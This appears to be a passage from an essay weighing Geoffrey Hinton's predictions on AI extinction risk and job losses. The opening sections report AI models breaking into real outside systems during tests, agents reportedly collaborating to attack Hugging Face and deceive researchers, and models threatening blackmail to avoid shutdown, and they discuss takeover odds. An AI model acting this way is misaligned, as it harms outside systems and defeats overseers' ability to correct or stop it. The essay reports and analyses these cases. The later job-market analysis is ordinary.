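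Current models provide some evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examined cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

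Other incidents are closer to what Hinton fears. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hinton told The Atlantic that the agents had worked out how to collaborate and conspired to deceive the researchers. He also cites models that threatened blackmail to avoid being turned off, although the best-known cases come from scenarios that researchers designed to give a model few other options.

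In all of these cases, the models seem to have been pursuing something people had asked for, or protecting their ability to pursue it. These cases support Hinton's claim that harmful subgoals can grow out of ordinary tasks, and they make LeCun's picture of reliably obedient machines harder to accept. But they don't show that any model has the goal of lasting control over people. Hinton similarly says that today's systems mainly try to achieve whatever goal they are given, and that human well-being comes second.

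### How much is a gut figure worth?

Hinton has not broken his estimate into parts. The following illustration is the author's own, and its inputs are assumptions:

chance AI wipes people out = chance superintelligence is built × chance it wants control × chance it succeeds

Suppose the first chance is 80% and the last is close to 100%, as Hinton's argument implies. His 10% estimate then requires a 12.5% chance that superintelligence wants control (0.8 × 0.125 = 0.1), and his 20% estimate requires a 25% chance. These figures assume that every successful takeover is fatal. If only half were, the required chances would double to 25% and 50%.

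Small changes to the other assumptions have large effects on the estimate. Someone persuaded by Narayanan and Kapoor might give a hostile superintelligence only a 20% chance of success, which would reduce Hinton's range to 2 to 4%. Yudkowsky's near certainty applies only if someone builds superintelligence, so it should be compared with the 12.5 to 25% that Hinton's estimate implies for that case. Their estimates are then slightly closer, but still far apart.

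Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that Hinton's figure was "not grounded on science" and that all his predictions had been wrong. Huang's company profits from AI, but others with less at stake have made a more careful version of the complaint. In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash because they have records of millions of crashes. No such records exist for superintelligence, and there is no accepted theory for calculating what a superintelligence would do. They concluded that governments should not base policy on such numbers.

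Hinton replied to Huang, through the Guardian, that he was pointing to a serious risk and not predicting anything specific. If you heard that a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, he said, you wouldn't get on. That is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it doesn't support his particular number, because most people would also refuse to board at 1%. Giving up AI would also mean losing the medical and educational benefits that Hinton himself expects, which is a much bigger loss than missing a bus.

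Hinton's figure is best read as a claim that the risk is neither negligible nor nearly certain. Experts disagree even about that. When The Conversation asked five of them whether AI poses an existential risk, three said no. But ignoring the danger because nobody can measure it amounts to assuming its probability is near zero, and that assumption is no better supported than Hinton's guess.

### What Hinton has proposed since

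Two months after the interview, Hinton developed the mother and baby comparison into a proposal. He told the Ai4 conference that companies should give AI "maternal instincts" so that it would care about people even after it became smarter than them. He thought most such systems would not want to remove the instinct, because they would not want people to die. LeCun called this a simplified version of his own plan to build in objectives and guardrails. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist at Stanford, thought this framed the problem wrongly and preferred AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. The proposal's practical weakness is that nobody knows how to train an instinct that would survive in a system able to change itself.

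In October 2025 Hinton signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, and strong public support. This went considerably further than his June interview, in which he told Bartlett that people were "not going to stop it". In remarks carried by Tuoi Tre News in April 2026, he still complained that very little work on AI went into safety, putting the share at "maybe one percent".

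On 16 September 2026, Hinton addressed a private briefing for US senators of both parties. Senator Bernie Sanders convened it, and the other speakers included the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack, according to Stan's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026). Hinton told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. He liked an idea raised there, that developers should have to prove a model is safe before release, as drug companies do. In an October interview summarised in Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he was slightly more optimistic after the briefing, but noted that the senators who came were already worried about AI.

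That month he and about 400 other scientists signed an open letter, which Constantin describes, asking for a global organisation to decide how securely developers must confine models with hacking abilities. The organisation would also record any escapes. The proposal is more modest than a ban and easier to check. It is slightly at odds with his view that a superintelligence can't be contained, though it could still give people more time while models are weaker than that.

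By November he sounded gloomier. TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off never developing* reports his view that governments may not regulate AI properly until a serious incident happens. He told Channel 4 News that people could still do a lot to prevent the worst, but were putting far too little effort into figuring out how to share the planet with a superintelligence.

### Will anyone slow AI down?

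Hinton told Bartlett, "I don't believe we're going to slow it down." He said that countries compete with each other, companies compete within each country, and China would not slow down if the United States did. IT World Canada's *The world according to Hinton* explains that he didn't sign the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause because he already thought slowing down was neither feasible nor the main point. He wanted the effort to go into making AI benevolent.

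In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay saying companies must slow the pace at which they improve AI. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that leading companies in democratic countries agree on limits to how fast capabilities advance, and that governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian countries. OpenAI and SpaceX backed his call. Hinton called Amodei's warning sensible and said it would be foolish to build superintelligence before anyone knew how to control it. He said the companies' support was better than nothing but not good enough, and that the government needed independent evaluators to test their models.

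Kennedy places Hinton firmly among those who want to slow AI down. Hinton has changed his mind about what to ask for, but he hasn't clearly withdrawn his prediction. In the October interview he still said AI development would not stop, because AI is too useful and too profitable.

The prediction has held so far. Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step, which improves oversight without slowing development. The second step needs government help, including exemptions from competition law, and the third needs China's cooperation. Anthropic and OpenAI had both released stronger models by the end of November. Hinton did not foresee that the heads of competing companies would publicly ask for a slowdown. Their support makes an agreement more plausible than it looked in June 2025, but each still has the reason to keep going that Hinton described to Bartlett.

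## Will AI take most office work, and is plumbing a safe choice?

Bartlett asked Hinton whether "huge job displacement" was more probable than not, and Hinton said it definitely was. When Bartlett asked for a time frame, Hinton said he thought it was already beginning. In The Singju Post's transcript, he never says how many jobs will disappear or by when.

That makes the forecast very hard to test. American employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month, so "huge" displacement could describe a normal year. Hinton also didn't distinguish between people losing particular jobs, which can happen while total employment grows, and people being unable to find any work.

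He has since been a little more specific. In September 2025 he told the Financial Times that AI would create "massive unemployment", as Ma (2026) recounts in *‘Godfather of AI’ says the technology will create massive unemployment*. Ma noted that layoffs had not spiked, although entry-level openings seemed to be shrinking. That December Hinton told CNN that in 2026 AI would be able to replace "many, many jobs", according to Ma (2025) in *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get even better*. He added that within a few years AI would handle software projects that take people a month, and that very few engineers would then be needed. But his dates are for what AI will be able to do, and employers may take years to act on it.

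### One person doing the work of five

Hinton's main example is his niece, who answers letters of complaint to a health service. Each reply used to take her 25 minutes. Now she scans the complaint into a chatbot and checks the letter it writes, which takes five minutes. She can do the work of five people, so Hinton concludes that the service needs a fifth as many people in her job.

This follows only if the number of letters stays the same. Whether it does depends on the elasticity of demand, which is how strongly the amount people buy responds to price. At an elasticity of 0, people buy the same amount at any price, while at 1, halving the price doubles the amount they buy.

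Suppose the price of a reply falls in step with the time it takes, to a fifth of what it was. Demand then grows by a factor of 5 to the power of the elasticity. Each worker now does five times as much, so the number of workers needed is that amount divided by 5:

jobs after ÷ jobs before = 5^elasticity ÷ 5 = 5^(elasticity − 1)

| Elasticity | Work demanded, compared with before | Jobs, compared with before |
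|---|---|---|
| 0 | the same | 20% |
| 0.5 | 2.2 times | 45% |
| 1 | 5 times | 100% |
| 1.5 | 11.2 times | 224% |

Complaint letters belong near the top of the table. Patients don't pay for replies, so cheaper replies won't make them complain more, though being able to write complaints with chatbots might.

Hinton makes an exception for healthcare because he thinks there is "almost no limit" to how much of it people can absorb. If doctors became five times as efficient, he said, everyone could have five times as much healthcare for the same price. That describes an elasticity of exactly 1, at which the number of jobs for doctors stays the same.

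The best-known experiment on this found a much weaker response. In the 1970s and early 1980s, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, gave families insurance plans that charged them different shares of their medical bills. Its researchers put the elasticity at about 0.2, which in the formula would leave only 28% of the jobs. But a small change in a patient's bill differs greatly from a fivefold increase in what doctors can do. Where patients wait months for an appointment, more efficient doctors would first work through the queue, so unmet need is a better reason for Hinton's exemption than price.

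The press made Hinton's exemption for healthcare sound narrower than it was. The headline of Burleigh's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says this sector will be safe* (2025) adds that "even then" only the very skilled will hold down a job. Hinton was talking about the whole economy when he made the remark about skill, and he had not yet mentioned healthcare.

The formula assumes that wages are the only cost, that employers pass on the whole saving and that the elasticity stays the same over a very large change in price. If wages are half the cost, the price falls by just 40%, and even at an elasticity of 1 employment drops to a third of its original level. The formula also leaves out the cost of AI and any work that displaced people find elsewhere.

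Few workers have saved as much time as Hinton's niece. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that Danish workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their working time on average. A gain that small would eliminate about 3% of jobs even if demand didn't grow. But their surveys date from 2023 and 2024, and the models have improved a great deal since.

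### Is this different from cash machines?

Hinton himself raised the usual counterexample, that many bank tellers kept their jobs after cash machines were installed and got to do more interesting things. According to the economist James Bessen, the average American urban branch went from 20 tellers to 13 between 1988 and 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, and banks opened 43% more of them, which made up for most of the lost jobs. Deregulation also helped by letting banks expand into new areas.

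The number of tellers later fell, from roughly 560,000 in 2010 to 364,000 in 2022, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Customers had started to bank on their phones and had fewer reasons to visit a branch, so banks closed many branches. The full history therefore supports Hinton better than the version he gave. Tellers kept their jobs when cash machines took over one of their tasks, but many of those jobs disappeared once customers no longer needed the branch. Even so, the losses came about four decades after the first cash machines, so many tellers had time to retire or change jobs.

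Hinton thinks AI is different from earlier technologies because it could also do whatever new jobs it creates. The economist David Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had occupations that did not exist in 1940. But Hinton argues that once AI can do all mundane intellectual labour, only very skilled people will find work that it can't do.

Some economists reply that people would have work even then, because computing power is limited and companies would use it where AI has the greatest advantage. This argument is sound, but the remaining jobs might not pay enough to live on. Hinton's conclusion is reasonable if AI can do all such work, but he has misjudged a profession in this way before.

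### The radiologists

Hinton said in 2016 that "People should stop training radiologists now", according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025). He thought it was completely obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though The New Republic also quotes his caveat that "It might be 10 years".

Both deadlines have passed. The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in the last ten years, according to an economist quoted in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. *Premature Autopsy*, in The Pennsylvania Gazette, reports that the number of American medical students choosing diagnostic radiology nearly doubled between 2020 and 2024. But the New Republic's writer, who works in the field, knew people who had chosen other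 careers because of predictions like Hinton's. Hinton's advice proved wrong, because there is a shortage of radiologists, and it may have made that shortage slightly worse.

Hinton first explained, in May 2025, that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists*. In a June 2026 interview with Big Technology, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, he gave two reasons for the mistake. First, demand for healthcare is elastic, so cheaper readings led to more scans. Second, he had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who "didn't particularly like people" and only interpreted scans.

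He also said he hadn't thought of his remark as a public statement, since it was "just a lecture at a hospital". He seems to have misremembered, since Quiroz-Gutierrez places the remark at a machine learning conference in Toronto. The economist Joshua Gans was in the audience, and he writes in *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016* that he found the argument compelling at the time. But when Gans and his colleagues wrote a book on AI, they listed five roles that people would keep, at least for a while. These included choosing which image to take, using live images during procedures and overruling the machine.

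Hinton's second reason is more convincing. Caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, but the population was also ageing and more Americans had health insurance. The time savings have also been modest so far. Rad AI, a company whose software drafts the conclusions of radiology reports, says it saves a radiologist close to an hour per shift. American public insurance pays for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading, so hospitals could not have replaced radiologists even with perfect software.

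*The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026) treats this failed forecast as a reason to distrust people who call for heavy regulation of AI. One forecast about one profession is too little evidence for that. A more useful lesson is that Hinton judged a whole job by one person who did one part of it. He may be doing the same with his niece, whose colleagues perhaps also investigate complaints and talk to the people who made them.

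### Call centres, paralegals and new graduates

Hinton is surest about call centres. He told Bartlett that he would be terrified if he worked in one. In the Big Technology interview, he said AI would replace all the people who handle things like billing complaints, because they are poorly trained, badly paid and often don't know the right answer. *Where will call center workers go*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that there is a fixed "lump of calls" to answer, so demand would barely rise if calls became cheaper (an elasticity near 0). It says a call costs $2 to $10 with a person but would cost pennies with AI.

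The company Revelio Labs tracks employment largely through online professional profiles. Its paper *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) found that the number of call centre workers worldwide was 5.3% below its peak in December 2023. The fall began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of chatbots. In the middle-income countries studied, half of the call centre workers who moved to another job went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay.

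The Philippines' call centre industry, one of the world's largest, is still adding jobs. The country's contact centre association counted 1.68 million full-time staff, up 4%, according to Ayeng's *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (2026). The association has an interest in sounding optimistic, but The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) also describes a growing industry, with entry-level work as its weak point.

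AI may be contributing to both trends. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that AI makes it easier to trade labour between countries by lowering language barriers. Automatic translation had a similar effect on goods earlier, when translating eBay listings increased international exports by 17.5%. If AI is now doing the same for labour, it could help move a job from Ohio to Manila and later replace the worker in Manila. CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026) reports that automation has already begun taking over some tasks there.

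The evidence so far supports Hinton on the direction for call centres, but a fall of about 5% in nearly three years is far from replacing everyone. According to the LessWrong essay, some companies that dismissed their call centre workers soon rehired them. Hinton's interviewer in June also relayed an argument from people who build these systems that when AI handles simple requests such as password resets, staff can spend longer on calls that are worth more to the business.

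In a more dramatic example, Bartlett said the chief executive of a well-known company had told him that its staff had fallen from just over 7,000 to 3,600 and would reach 3,000 by the end of the summer, because AI agents could handle 80% of customer enquiries. Bartlett didn't name the company, so nobody can check how many of those jobs it would have cut without AI.

Hinton's claim that paralegals won't be needed for very long has less support. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects little or no change in the number of paralegals between 2024 and 2034, though such projections tend to assume gradual change. In *‘Godfather of AI’ thinks tech won’t hurt plumbers*, Fontes cites a senior partner at the law firm Simmons & Simmons, who said clients "don't completely trust" AI with complex, high-stakes work. But clients might trust it with the routine documents that paralegals often prepare.

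Hinton relied on an article in The Atlantic about how hard it had become for new graduates to find jobs. Two months after the interview, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford published much better evidence in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They used records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs, even after allowing for changes that affected each company as a whole. Older workers in the same jobs saw no such decline.

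Other studies find almost no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard linked their surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including customer support and legal work, to official records of pay and hours. They ruled out average effects on either larger than about 1%. In October 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale University looked at how quickly Americans were moving between types of job and found no clear disruption in the 33 months since ChatGPT's release.

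These findings conflict less than they seem to. Young people in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce, so companies could stop hiring them without changing the national average much. The Stanford result is the best support for Hinton's view that displacement has begun, but it can't prove that AI was responsible, because interest rates also rose sharply in 2022 and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. All three studies end in 2025 or earlier, so they don't cover the effects of the stronger models of 2026.

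Fewer junior jobs could also cause problems later. Patrick O'Donnell and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, worry that AI will take over the routine work that beginners learn from. They run training programmes, so they have a stake in the question, and they offer no data on it. But a law firm that stops training juniors will eventually run short of experienced lawyers, unless AI can replace them too.

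### Should people train as plumbers?

Hinton recommends plumbing because he thinks it will be "a long time" before machines match skilled hands, though he didn't say they never will. Roboticists have noticed since the 1980s that tasks people find hard, such as chess, are often easier for computers than things a small child can do, such as picking up an unfamiliar toy. A plumber works in a different building every day, reaches behind things and judges by feel how far a corroded joint will turn. Language models were able to learn from trillions of words on the internet, but there is no comparable store of data about touch.

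Robots are improving, though. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated a model that let robots tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had never been in. The same year, 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot, with people ready to guide it remotely through tasks it couldn't do. Replacing a valve is much harder than tidying up, but someone choosing a trade needs the work to last about forty years.

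Hinton guesses that superintelligence will arrive in 10 to 20 years, and he expects AI to be better than people at everything after that. If he is right, an 18-year-old who began training as a plumber when the interview came out would be between 28 and 38 when it arrived. Learning the trade takes four or five years, so by Hinton's own timeline, plumbing might offer as little as five years of secure work.

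The advice also gets weaker as more people follow it. If office workers retrain in large numbers, they will compete for the same plumbing jobs and push down pay. Licensing and long apprenticeships would slow this, but they would also make it harder for displaced workers to enter the trade. Enrolment at American community colleges that focus on vocational courses rose by 16% in 2023, according to the National Student Clearinghouse. That was two years before the interview, and rising university costs probably contributed more to the increase than AI did.

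Plumbers also need customers who can pay. An unemployed accountant will still call someone about a burst pipe but may put off a new bathroom. Many plumbers depend on construction, which lost more than a quarter of its American jobs between 2006 and 2011. For now, AI is adding to demand. Jensen Huang said in 2025 that building data centres would require hundreds of thousands of electricians, plumbers and carpenters, though this work could disappear if the building boom ends.

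Near the end of the interview, Hinton said that plumbers are "pretty well paid". Their median pay in the United States was $62,970 in 2024, well above the $49,500 median for all workers. But it was only slightly more than the $61,010 median for paralegals, and plumbers get injured more often than the average worker.

Plumbing is a sensible choice for someone who would enjoy it, and it is probably safer than routine office work for the next several years. But Hinton's reasoning applies equally to many other jobs that require skilled manual work in unpredictable surroundings. Radiographers, who position patients and take scans, are one example. In the San Francisco Bay Area they earn a median of about $142,000 without needing a bachelor's degree, according to O'Donnell and Jones, and the region has about 600 fewer than expected for its size.

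### Why money might not be enough

Hinton expects the people AI replaces to lose out and the companies that supply or use it to gain, though he said a big increase in productivity would make everybody better off in a society that shared things fairly. He thinks a wide gap between rich and poor makes for "very nasty societies". He told the Financial Times that AI would make a few people much richer and most people poorer, and he blamed the capitalist system for this rather than AI.

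Bartlett suggested a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Hinton called it "a good start" because it would stop people starving. But he thinks many people's dignity depends on their job, and they need to feel useful. He gave this as his reason for calling joblessness the biggest threat to human happiness.

An experiment in Bangladesh supports him. For *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees to receive paid work, the same amount of money without work, or neither. Work improved their wellbeing substantially more than money alone, and 66% of those who had jobs were willing to continue for a while without pay. But refugees in a camp have very little else to do, so the result may not apply to a rich country where most people have stopped working and nobody looks down on them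 for it.

Retired people are an obvious counterexample, since many live happily on a pension. They have usually had a career first, however, and their friends are often retired too. A 25-year-old who has never found a job is in a very different position. (Hinton said he had done "a very bad job" of retiring himself.)

Hinton offered no policy for giving people a sense of purpose. When Bartlett said urgent action was needed but he didn't know what, Hinton replied that it depended on the political system, and that political systems were "all going in the wrong direction at present".
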